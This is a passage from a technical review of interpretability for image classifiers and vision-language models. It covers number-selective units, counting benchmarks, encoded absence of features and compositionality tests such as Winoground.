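With three crops, the maximum is almost as accurate as the sum, although it discards the number of objects. The explicit count is nearly seven points worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. A single crop, which leaves at most one separate object to count, already gives 67.8% accuracy. Cropping therefore more likely helped SpLiCE recognise which objects were present, and the improvement over the whole-image bottleneck doesn't show that OCB used the number of objects.

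Using more than three crops lowered the best accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to faulty and redundant boxes, since a single false detection can break a rule that excludes a category.

Counts did help on PASCAL VOC, where the task is to name the object classes in a photograph. With three crops, using the count gave a mean average precision of 85.7, compared with 83.8 for the maximum. But this task doesn't require counting objects either. A count of two may only mean that the whole image and a crop agree, which makes the object's presence more certain. A test of counting would need classes that differ only in the number of instances, such as two cats and three cats.

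### Units tuned to number

Explanations of ordinary classifiers need number words only if the classifiers represent number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network on ImageNet and then gave it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. When all dots are the same size, more dots also cover more area, so the researchers added a set of pictures with constant total area and density, and another with varied shapes inside an outline of constant size.

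A unit was considered number-selective if its activation differed reliably with the number of dots but not between the sets of pictures. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this standard. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it. A small classifier given only these units' activations was 81% accurate at detecting whether two pictures had the same number of dots, where chance is 50%.

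Zhang and Wu (2020) objected in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that seven pictures for each combination of number and set were too few. With 20 pictures, about 2% of units qualified, and with 80, none did. With seven, 12.8% of units qualified even in an untrained network. Zhang and Wu concluded that the network has no number sense.

This conclusion is too strong. A unit qualifies only if the test finds no effect of the picture set, and with more pictures even a tiny effect of dot size becomes detectable. The result shows that hardly any unit responds to number alone, but many units could still encode number mixed with other quantities. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count dots, though, about 60% of units qualified even with 100 pictures per combination. That network was 95.6% accurate on familiar kinds of pictures but only 64.2% accurate when dot sizes varied 50% more,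 so even training on number evidently doesn't fully separate it from size.

In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) used more images, 600 showing zero to four dots, and still found that 10.5% of units were selective for number. In the untrained version of the network, 16.9% of units were.

### What varies along with number

Holding one quantity constant makes another vary. If N round dots share a fixed total area A, each has a radius of √(A/πN), and the total length of their edges is

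N × 2π√(A/πN) = 2√(πAN)

When the total area is the same, four times as many dots have twice as much edge. A network with many edge detectors could use this difference to estimate number. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* reports that number had the largest influence when people and deep networks compared dot displays, followed by total perimeter. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* estimates number from a summary of the contrast in the whole image, which also depends on density. A network wouldn't need to separate any objects to produce this kind of number signal.

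Training on photographs seems to separate these quantities to some extent. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of 12 models. In AlexNet, training made little difference to the share of number-selective units or to simple comparisons of number. But when the network had to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, and that picture contained fewer white dots, the untrained version was right 49.9% of the time and the trained one 60.6%. In all 12 models, the directions that encode number and those that encode proportion were further apart after training.

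Cho and colleagues then edited the activations to change the angle between these directions. With a wider angle, removing one quantity did less damage to the readout of the other, but a linear classifier could decode both about as well as before. Accurate decoding of number therefore doesn't establish that a direction encodes only number, which is the same problem TCAV had with "red" and "triangular".

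*Visual number sense for real-world scenes* provides some evidence from pictures of real objects rather than dots. With area and density matched, the number of objects could be read from the joint activity of AlexNet's units, and this depended on training. But in all these experiments, the researchers added the classifier or comparison that read out the number. None of the experiments shows that a network's output for "bicycle" or any other ImageNet class depends on number.

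### Number words in CLIP

A user can add "three dogs" to a CLIP-based vocabulary, but the score may depend mostly on "dogs". *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, a set of 540 captioned images that each show two to ten of some object. The test compares each image with nine captions that differ only in the number word. A standard CLIP model chose the correct caption for 31.7% of images (guessing would give 11.1%). When the researchers searched for images of more than three objects, CLIP often returned images with arbitrary numbers of them.

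The researchers suggest that captions rarely give exact numbers above six, and that nouns are usually enough to match a caption to its image. They therefore fine-tuned CLIP with an additional loss:

L = −log [exp(v·t) / (exp(v·t) + exp(v·t′))]

Here v is the image's vector, t is the vector of the correct caption, and t′ is the vector of the same caption with a wrong number. Accuracy on CountBench rose to 75.9%, compared with 44.3% after fine-tuning on the same images without the extra loss. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same. CLIP's design evidently allows it to distinguish small numbers, but its usual training does little to develop this ability.

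### Current vision-language models

Newer models count far better than older ones. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on synthetic images of 1 to 100 objects, with 12 possible answers. CLIP was right 20.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 84.0%. The four best models were as accurate when the objects' total area stayed constant as when it grew with their number, so they probably didn't rely on area. Linear classifiers could predict the number of objects from early layers of the image encoders, and differences in performance were mostly associated with the language models attached to the encoders.

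In *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), the best model counted everyday objects correctly in 92.9% of photographs containing up to 20 of them. The best average over 20 kinds of counting question was 76.9%. On crowded synthetic images, most models gave the exact number less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 49% of these images and came within 5% of it for 79%.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a model's answer depends on separate objects. The researchers trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board, with each stone the size of one image patch. They used a linear classifier to identify the patches that contained black stones, then masked the activations of one to five of those patches. The model's answer fell by exactly the number of patches masked. This is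 much stronger evidence that the model uses the separate stones to count than decoding alone would be, though real objects rarely fit neatly into one patch.

The model was trained on boards with at most 49 stones, and its accuracy on boards with more stones was zero. Yet adding up the classifier's detections gave the correct number for up to 120 stones. The image encoder had kept the stones separate, but the model couldn't use this information to give a count outside its training range.

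### When the object determines the count

A model can also get the number of parts right without counting them. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces 554 pairs of images in which the second has an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

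In 77% of the errors on edited images, the model gave the usual number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the bias must come mainly from recognising the object in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered. Models gave the usual number more often after the researchers removed a part than after they added one.

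This is a problem for a concept bottleneck that uses such a model to count wheels. The model may output "two" because it recognises a bicycle, and the bottleneck would then wrongly present "two wheels" as the reason for the label "bicycle". High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't rule this out, because nearly all the bicycles in them have two visible wheels.

### Two wheels, so a bicycle

"Two wheels, so a bicycle" explains a decision only if it identifies two separate wheels and the decision changes when the number of wheels crosses a threshold. Marking each wheel in the image would let a user check whether the same wheel was detected twice, and may also help the model count. According to the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting systems when prompted to locate each instance first.

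Counting wheels also requires a definition of a separate wheel. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs with mirrors and glass. One shows four cats and a reflection of one of them, so five cats are visible. Each type of object in an image has a group of about seven questions, some about visible appearances and others about physical objects. The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.4% of groups, compared with 96.0% for people. These scenes are unusual, but the same problem arises when a shop window reflects a bicycle. The wheels must also belong to the same object, because two unicycles side by side also have two wheels. Binding in vision transformers is weakest between neighbouring objects of the same class, such as these unicycles.

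To check whether the decision depends on the number of wheels, a researcher could remove one wheel, add a third, or enlarge one of the two. The last change increases the wheel's area and edge length but not the number of wheels. If enlarging a wheel alters the score as much as adding one does, "amount of wheel" is a better description than "two wheels".

The threshold is easy to overlook in a list of contributions. Suppose a linear layer receives the number of wheels n and computes these scores:

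unicycle = 0

bicycle = n − 1.5

tricycle = 2n − 4

The highest score is "unicycle" for one wheel, "bicycle" for two and "tricycle" for three, so the layer classifies all three correctly. But a third wheel also raises the bicycle score, from 0.5 to 1.5, and the tricycle score is higher only because it rises to 2. An explanation that lists only the contributions to "bicycle" would therefore present every extra wheel as further evidence for a bicycle. To show why the answer is "bicycle" for exactly two wheels, it has to include the competing scores or state that the answer requires at least two wheels and fewer than three.

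## Features whose absence matters

In the wheel example, the linear layer classifies a picture with one wheel as a unicycle because a second wheel is missing. Natural classes can also differ by a missing feature. A horse looks roughly like a zebra without stripes, so a classifier could count the lack of stripes as evidence for "horse". A heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the picture, and most concept explanations list only features that are present.

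A weighted sum of pooled concept scores can't detect whether two parts touch, but it can use the absence of a feature. If "striped" has a negative weight for "horse", unstriped animals score higher than striped ones, and the vocabulary doesn't need a separate word for "unstriped". Finding out which absences a network responds to is harder, and deciding which of them belong in an explanation is harder still.

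### What "not striped" can mean

An explanation that includes "not striped" could refer to any of these facts:

| | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative weight | The class score subtracts the "striped" score | Read the weights |
| Spatial NOT | The regions where a unit is active don't overlap striped regions | Compare the unit's active regions with labelled images |
| Encoded absence | The unit's activation falls when someone adds stripes to the image | Edit the image |

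A negative weight doesn't guarantee an encoded absence. Suppose the "horse" score gives "striped" a weight of −2 and "animal fur" a weight of 2.5. If adding stripes raises both concept scores by 1, the "horse" score goes up by 0.5. A spatial NOT doesn't guarantee one either, because the unit may not react to stripes at all.

### A contribution of 0 or +1

Even a simple negative weight may or may not appear in an explanation. Suppose the weight of "striped" for the class "horse" is −2 and the concept score runs from 0 to 1. A contribution is always relative to some baseline m:

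contribution = −2 × (score − m)

| Picture | "Striped" score | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.5 (the mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Zebra | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Both baselines are valid, and they give the same total score because the mean baseline also lowers the constant term by 1. But a user who looks at the largest contributions for the horse will see "no stripes: +1" with the mean baseline and nothing about stripes with the zero baseline. The usual contribution, w_k c_k, uses a zero baseline. In the COCOLogic experiment, for instance, a category that SpLiCE doesn't detect scores exactly zero, so it contributes nothing even if the class rule forbids it.

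The mean baseline depends on the collection of pictures. The mean would be 0.5 in a collection where half the animals are zebras. If only 1% of the pictures contain stripes, the mean is 0.01 and the contribution shrinks to +0.02, even though the network is the same.

In prototype networks too, whether a prototype appears to count for or against a class can depend on the baseline. *These do not look like those* (Singh and Yow, 2021) describes a prototype network in which a match with another class's prototype counts against a class. In the ProtoPNet example, the clay-coloured sparrow also matched the head of a Brewer's sparrow, with a score of 1.447. If that head had a weight of −1 for "clay-coloured sparrow", it would contribute −1.447, which looks like evidence against the correct species. But if the average match were 2, the contribution relative to that average would be +0.553, and the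 explanation could be that the bird looks less like a Brewer's sparrow than the average bird does.

TCAV needs no baseline of this kind, because it measures how the class score changes when the activations move towards a concept. A TCAV score near 0 for stripes in horse photographs would mean that stripes lower the "horse" score in nearly all of them, which would be evidence of an encoded absence, at least for small changes in the activations.

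### Formulas with NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection by labelling each unit with a logical formula instead of a single word. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. As in Network Dissection, they scored each label by its overlap with the unit's most active regions. Their search starts from single concepts, adds one concept at a time with AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten formulas with the best overlap at each step. For unit 483 it found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

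Longer formulas fitted better, but the average overlap was still low, rising from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Ten of these combinations had the form "A and not B".

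The NOT in these formulas applies to each pixel separately, so a blue sky above brown water doesn't affect whether the water matches "water AND NOT blue". Suppose a set of images has 100 pixels of brown water and 150 of blue water, and a unit is active on exactly the brown ones. Its overlap with "water" is 100/250 = 0.4, and its overlap with "water AND NOT blue" is 1, so the search will choose the formula with NOT. But the unit could simply detect brown ripples and not respond to blue in any way.

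Mu and Andreas also ran an experiment related to this unit, which contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto". The colour affected the decision, but blue water may have raised the "grotto" score rather than lowered the "swimming hole" score. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

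Later work has extended the formulas without changing what NOT means. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) searches for a separate formula for each range of a unit's activation, not just the highest values. The labels for the lowest range don't necessarily name concepts that suppress the unit, because a unit can also have a low activation on a concept that is irrelevant to it. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), reports that these labels are often combinations such as "Sky OR Blue", and that most units get the same ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces the heuristic search with one guaranteed to find the best formula. This improves the overlap, but overlap measured on existing images cannot show what would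 happen if someone added the missing concept.

### Adding the missing concept

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define encoded absence through exactly this change. Let f_j(x, C) be the activation of unit j for an image x, where C is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The unit encodes the absence of the concept in the context of x if

f_j(x, C = 1) < f_j(x, C = 0)

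The unit may be internal to the network or an output such as the "horse" score. Ideally, everything else in the image stays the same, but adding a snout to a photograph always covers something up. The negation here applies to the whole input, unlike the negation in an "Elsewhere" concept, which applies to one patch.

The definition is easy to satisfy because any decrease counts, however small, and a "concept" can be any family of image patterns that affect the unit in the same way, even if people have no word for it.

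Hesse and colleagues also show how a network can build such a unit. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a source of positive activation. For example, a unit for Irish setters could compute

a = max(0, 3s − 2q)

where s is the strength of setter features and q is the strength of a spaniel's snout. With s = 1, the activation is 3 without the snout and 1 with it. Without the positive source, the activation would be 0 in both cases. The source can be another concept, as here, or an average over the previous layer, or a constant. A network can even manage without a negative weight if a layer normalizes its activations, because anything that raises the other units then lowers this one.

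The basic design goes back to McCulloch and Pitts, who modelled neurons as logical switches in the 1940s. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes how they would construct NOT from a constantly active input and an inhibitory one. AND and NOT together are enough to build any logical function, but the paper notes that the number of terms can grow exponentially and that the construction doesn't explain how a system could learn it. The setter unit likewise shows only that networks can encode absences.

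### Searching images of other classes

Standard attribution misses encoded absences because it is applied to images of the target class, which lack the relevant features. If stripes lower the "horse" score, a heatmap for "horse" could mark them as negative evidence, but photographs of horses contain no stripes. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for "horse" on photographs of other classes, such as zebras, and look for regions with negative values. They call this non-target attribution.

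Feature visualization needs a similar change when a concept's absence matters. The technique usually searches for the image or patch that activates a unit most, which will contain as little as possible of any concept that suppresses the unit. Minimizing the activation instead reveals the suppressing concept. The search has to use the activation before the network sets negative values to zero, since otherwise a suppressed unit looks the same as an inactive one.

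Hesse and colleagues tried both methods on a small network they built by hand, modeled on a motion detector in the fly's visual system. One of its outputs adds left-to-right movement and subtracts right-to-left movement. Ordinary attribution marked only the left-to-right movement, while non-target attribution marked the right-to-left movement as negative. The least activating patch also showed that movement.

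Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation is new. Some adversarial attacks already use the derivative of one class's score on an image of another class, and earlier visualization work minimized activations. Hesse and colleagues contribute the interpretation and the experiments. They note that negative attributions can be noise, so a red region on a heatmap doesn't by itself show that the model encodes a feature's absence.

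### The green-pixel model

Hesse and colleagues tested whether training produces encoded absences. They generated black images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and added one green pixel to the images of class 1 but not class 2. A network with two layers of two units each learned to separate the two classes. One unit in its first layer responds to green and the other to red and blue. The class 2 output adds the red-and-blue unit's activation and subtracts the green unit's, as in the construction described above.

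Ordinary attribution for class 2 marked the red and blue pixels, so a user would conclude that they define the class. Non-target attribution on an image of class 1 marked the green pixel as negative. Adding a green pixel to images of class 2 lowered the average class 2 output from 0.22 to −0.11, which directly confirms that the model encodes the absence of green.

As a simplified example, suppose each red or blue pixel adds 1 to the class 2 output and each green pixel subtracts 15.

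| Red and blue pixels | Green pixel | Class 2 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10 |
| 10 | yes | −5 |
| 40 | yes | 25 |
| 0 | no | 0 |

"No green pixel" describes the output well for images like those in the training set. It is wrong for an image with a green pixel and 40 others, because the positive source outweighs the green pixel. It also fails on a completely black image, which has no green pixel, because the actual network has no constant terms and must give 0 for both classes. An accurate explanation therefore has to include both the positive source and the missing feature.

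The class 1 output also encodes the absence of red pixels, although red doesn't help to separate the classes. So an encoded absence can be a side effect of the weights that doesn't help with the task. Because the network didn't always learn the task, the researchers trained it five times and kept the best run.

### Patches in the corner of a photograph

Hesse and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and, for each unit in the last layer before the classifier, found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-pixel-wide patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. The table shows averages over all units.

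| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches control for the pasted edges and the covered corner. In VGG19, the least activating patches lower the average by about 2, and random patches account for only 0.30 of that drop. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern with smaller activations, though the effect varies in its earlier layers and is relatively weak in the middle of the network.

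Patches showing the concept that follows NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas had no more effect than random patches. For units with such a formula, the average in VGG19 was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with the NOT patches, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. This result supports the distinction between spatial NOT and encoded absence. It doesn't refute the formulas, because "water AND NOT blue" is about the colour of the water itself and implies nothing about the effect of a blue patch in the corner.

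The result for the vision transformer is weaker evidence. Its class token hardly reacted to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest activation among the image's tokens instead. They had chosen the patches because the unit's activation on them was low, so the lowest value may come from the pasted patch itself rather than from the patch suppressing the response to the rest of the photograph.

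The drop in VGG19 also overstates the change that reaches the rest of the network. The average falls to −0.38 with 64-pixel patches, so the researchers must have measured it before VGG19 sets negative values to zero. A strongly negative value in the corner lowers this average, but the next layer receives only a zero from that corner.

The effect was statistically significant in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absence is a systematic property of such models. That is probably true under their definition, but that definition counts any decrease in activation, and some patches will lower the activation of almost every unit with negative weights. An untrained network would be a useful control, because its units have negative weights too.

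### Effects on the predicted class

In a separate test, Hesse and colleagues found the most important unit for each validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then pasted the eight patches that activate this unit least onto the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

Most of this difference probably isn't due to absence. A patch that suppresses a unit for one dog breed may show the face of another breed, and the network may change its answer because it recognises that face. The researchers therefore repeated the test while preventing any unit's activation from rising above its original value. The prediction then changed in 8.2% of cases with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. The remaining 4.7-point difference is the best evidence that encoded absences affect ordinary ImageNet decisions. It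 could understate the effect, because the patches targeted only one unit per photograph.

Hesse and colleagues give three examples of units that respond to one class and encode the absence of features from similar classes. One responds to Border collies and is suppressed by Leonbergers, another large, long-haired breed. This makes sense for fine distinctions, since ruling out a Leonberger helps more in recognising a collie than ruling out a car. However, the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches for each unit. The full sets were more mixed, and they do not report how often the pattern occurs.

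### The skin-lesion experiment

Encoded absences matter in practice when removing shortcuts from a classifier. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a network can learn to recognise the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues made the patch a perfect predictor in training by adding an artificial one to every benign image and to no malignant image, then fine-tuned a variant of ResNet-50.

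A common remedy is to penalize the network during training for any attribution that falls on the patch. Researchers usually apply this penalty to the correct class, here "benign". Hesse and colleagues call this presence debiasing and extend it to the other class:

loss = classification loss + λ (|A_benign| + |A_malignant|) / patch area

Here A is the attribution inside the patch for each output, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For a fair comparison, presence debiasing alone uses 2λ|A_benign|. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. In the reversed set, the malignant lesions have the patch and the benign ones don't.

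| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Average, no patches | Average, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Trained without patches | 0.84 | 0.77 | not tested | 0.81 | not tested |

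Presence debiasing fails on the reversed set because its penalty on the benign output does not stop a patch from lowering the malignant output. The network's answer depends on which of the two outputs is higher, so a patch can produce the answer "benign" by raising the benign output or by lowering the malignant one. After this training, non-target attribution for "malignant" marked the patch as negative evidence.

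Penalizing both outputs clearly helps, but calling the model "largely debiased" is too generous. Adding a patch to malignant images still lowers accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43, so the classifier misses more than half of these cancers. The researchers base their conclusion on images without patches, where the average accuracy of 0.81 equals that of a network trained without the shortcut. But the debiased network is less accurate on benign lesions (0.74 against 0.84) and more accurate on malignant ones (0.88 against 0.77), as one would expect if it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. An unfamiliar patch might also confuse a network that never learned the shortcut, so that network's score on malignant images with patches would be a useful comparison.

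In the reversed set, only 8% of the debiased network's attribution falls inside the patches, down from 47% without debiasing. A user who saw such a heatmap would wrongly assume that the patch hardly mattered. Training had penalized attribution inside the patches, and the network evidently reduced it while still depending partly on the patch.

The benefit also appeared when only half of the training images had the bias. Average accuracy on the reversed set was then 0.41 without debiasing, 0.46 with presence debiasing and 0.64 with both penalties. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the figures were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so the second penalty added much less. In all these experiments the researchers knew where the patch was and could outline it, which developers often can't do with a real shortcut.

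### Pertinent negatives

An earlier approach, *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), starts from the classifier's decision and borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal addition to the input that changes the predicted class. Adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3, for example, changes the prediction to 5, so the explanation for "3" includes the absence of that line.

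The method searches for an addition δ to the image x that minimizes

c · max(s_original − s_rival, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · reconstruction error

The first term shrinks as the highest-scoring rival class gains on the original class, and stops shrinking once the rival leads by κ. The next two keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. The last keeps the resulting image realistic by penalizing it if an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce such images, reproduces it poorly. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that all their pertinent negatives changed the class, but the search accepts only additions that change it.

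In an image of a digit, a feature can be added by brightening black pixels. In a photograph, black can itself be part of a feature, such as a cat's fur, so *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adds named attributes instead. It explains a classifier for age, sex and smiling using 11 attributes, including bangs, lipstick and high cheekbones. A generative network altered a face while penalties discouraged the removal of any attribute the face already had. One explanation for "not smiling" was the absence of high cheekbones, since smiling raises the cheeks. The penalties didn't always work, and one "addition" also removed a woman's bangs.

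For skin lesions, the same researchers used features that a network had learned, such as size and roundness. One lesion was classified as a melanoma because it was not "rounder". But "not round" and "irregular" mean the same thing here, so whether this counts as an absence depends on which end of the scale the feature is named after.

Pertinent negatives are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which give a small change that would lead to a different prediction. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing one is equivalent to computing the other. Both differ from encoded absence. Suppose a model gives class 3 a score of 5 and class 5 a score of 4, and the extra line raises the score for class 5 to 6 without changing the score for class 3. The line is a pertinent negative, but the output for class 3 doesn't encode its absence. Hesse and colleagues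 found a similar ambiguity with a counterfactual method that swaps patches between two images. In the green-pixel model, the method correctly identified the green pixel but couldn't show whether class 1 relied on its presence, class 2 on its absence, or both.

This ambiguity doesn't always matter for the decision. Adding 2 to one class's score has the same effect on the difference between two classes as subtracting 2 from the other's. But the ambiguity does matter to someone who wants to change the network, as the skin-lesion experiment showed.

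### Removing what is there

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) assigns a relevance score to any logical formula about the features in an image, including formulas with NOT. The method splits the prediction into a part for each feature alone and a part for each combination. A formula's relevance is the sum of the parts for which it is true. Suppose a network gives "happy" a score of 2 for a mouth alone, 1 for eyes alone and 2.5 for both. The part for the combination is then 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, which is the relevance of "mouth AND eyes". The relevance of "mouth AND NOT eyes" is 2, the part for the mouth alone.

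Schnake and colleagues applied this to a vision transformer that recognises facial expressions. In their examples, the mouth without the eyes was more important for a happy face, and the eyes without the mouth for a sad one. The relevance of "NOT mouth" also correlated with the network's score after the researchers painted over the mouth, so it could help predict how the network would perform on people wearing face masks.

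This NOT has yet another meaning. In the version based on removing features, the relevance of "NOT eyes" is the prediction without the eyes. A high value means that the network doesn't need the eyes to make the prediction, not that their absence supports it. The method can negate only features that are in the picture, so it could not give "no tears" as a reason for "happy" unless the face had tears to remove.

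### Which absences to report

A photograph of a horse lacks stripes, antlers, pianos and many other things, so an explanation needs a rule for choosing which absences to mention. The methods above imply different rules. The table uses invented scores for a photograph with a "horse" score of 5 and a "zebra" score of 3.

| Missing concept | Weight for "horse" | Mean score | Contribution against the mean | "Horse" score if added | Best rival if added |
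|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −0.5 | 0.8 | +0.40 | 4.5 | zebra, 3 |
| Stripes | −1 | 0.1 | +0.10 | 4 | zebra, 6 |
| Antlers | −3 | 0.02 | +0.06 | 2 | deer, 1 |

A mean baseline would rank "no person" first, because people are common in this collection. A search for the strongest suppression would rank "no antlers" first. Pertinent negatives would include only "no stripes", because stripes are the only single addition that changes the class. All these explanations describe the same network correctly, so we can't choose between them by accuracy.

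The mean baseline keeps the contributions of most irrelevant absences small. An absent concept with a mean of 0.001 and a weight of −2 contributes only 0.002. But a thousand such concepts would contribute 2 in total, more than any entry in the table, and a list of the largest contributions would include none of them.

Pertinent negatives suit a user who wants to know why the answer is "horse" and not something similar. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend them for similar classes. For a microwave and an airplane, they expect too many pertinent negatives for a user to take in. An explanation limited to pertinent negatives also omits absences that support the prediction without deciding it, such as the absence of antlers. With a fixed attribute list like that of Luss and colleagues, the people who write the list largely decide which absences an explanation can mention.

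Searching for the strongest suppression is better suited to finding unexpected shortcuts, because nobody has to name the concept first. For example, a list of attributes written by dermatologists would probably leave out coloured patches, but a search for whatever most lowers the "malignant" score would have a good chance of finding them. Computing attributions for every class on every image takes a lot of computation. Hesse and colleagues reduced this on ResNet-50 by computing them only for the images that contained a unit's ten least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178 for these images, compared with 112 for random images. The selection helps, but because random images also produce a lot of negative attribution, each candidate still needs to be tested with an edited image and a control patch.

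## Tests of composition in vision-language models

If concepts are phrases, "no stripes" and "cup on book" are easy to add to a concept vocabulary. Many bottleneck models score such phrases with CLIP, but the scores measure what the phrases describe only if CLIP responds to "no" and to word order. Researchers test this as compositionality, the ability to work out a phrase's meaning from its words and how they are combined. Most of them wanted to improve image search, but their results also indicate which phrases can serve as concepts.

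### "Cup on book" as a bottleneck input

Suppose a bottleneck model must distinguish photographs of a cup on a book from photographs of a book on a cup, and its vocabulary has a phrase for each. The table shows invented cosine similarities from two scorers, one insensitive to word order and one sensitive to it.

| Scorer | Photograph | "Cup on book" | "Book on cup" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
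| Blind | Cup on book | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.004 |
| Blind | Book on cup | 0.303 | 0.299 | 0.004 |
| Sensitive | Cup on book | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.004 |
| Sensitive | Book on cup | 0.299 | 0.303 | −0.004 |

The final layer can make up for small differences by using large weights. With the sensitive scorer, weights of 1,000 and −1,000 give 4 for the first photograph and −4 for the second, but with the blind scorer they give 4 for both. The layer could still separate these two photographs by the overall level of their scores, but that level probably reflects how visible the objects are, so it wouldn't help with new photographs.

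A scorer that is blind to the relation would have low accuracy on this task, but it could still be accurate on a task that doesn't need the relation. For a class such as "café table", the phrase "cup on book" could get a large weight just because the scorer detects cups and books. The explanation would then include a relation that the model never measured.

### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests models on 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". Four experts wrote the captions and found a photograph for each. For each pair, a model passes the text test if it scores each photograph higher with its own caption than with the other caption. It passes the image test if it scores each caption higher with its own photograph than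 with the other photograph, and the group test if it passes both of these tests.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL, the model with the best group score | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Some *Winoground* examples are hard for reasons other than composition. Some captions are idiomatic or ambiguous, and people passed the group test on only 41% of the examples that depend on this kind of pragmatics. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of all examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical text.

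That doesn't explain why CLIP did worse than random on the image test. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, trace many of these failures to the comparison between photographs, because one photograph often fits both captions better than the other does. For example, the sensitive scorer in the table gives "book on cup" 0.308 with the wrong photograph and 0.303 with the right one. In 60% of CLIP's failures on the image test, the two correct pairings had a higher total score than the two wrong ones, but the difference in overall fit between the photographs was larger than that margin.

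Anudeep and Poddar remove the difference by projecting each image vector away from the average of the two caption vectors. This raised CLIP's group score from 9% to 31%, the same as its text score. A bottleneck can get much the same benefit by subtracting one phrase's score from the other's, but only if its vocabulary contains both phrases and not just "cup on book". But subtraction doesn't help when a photograph scores higher with the wrong caption, and the five CLIP and SigLIP models that Anudeep and Poddar tested passed the text test on only 28 to 37% of examples.

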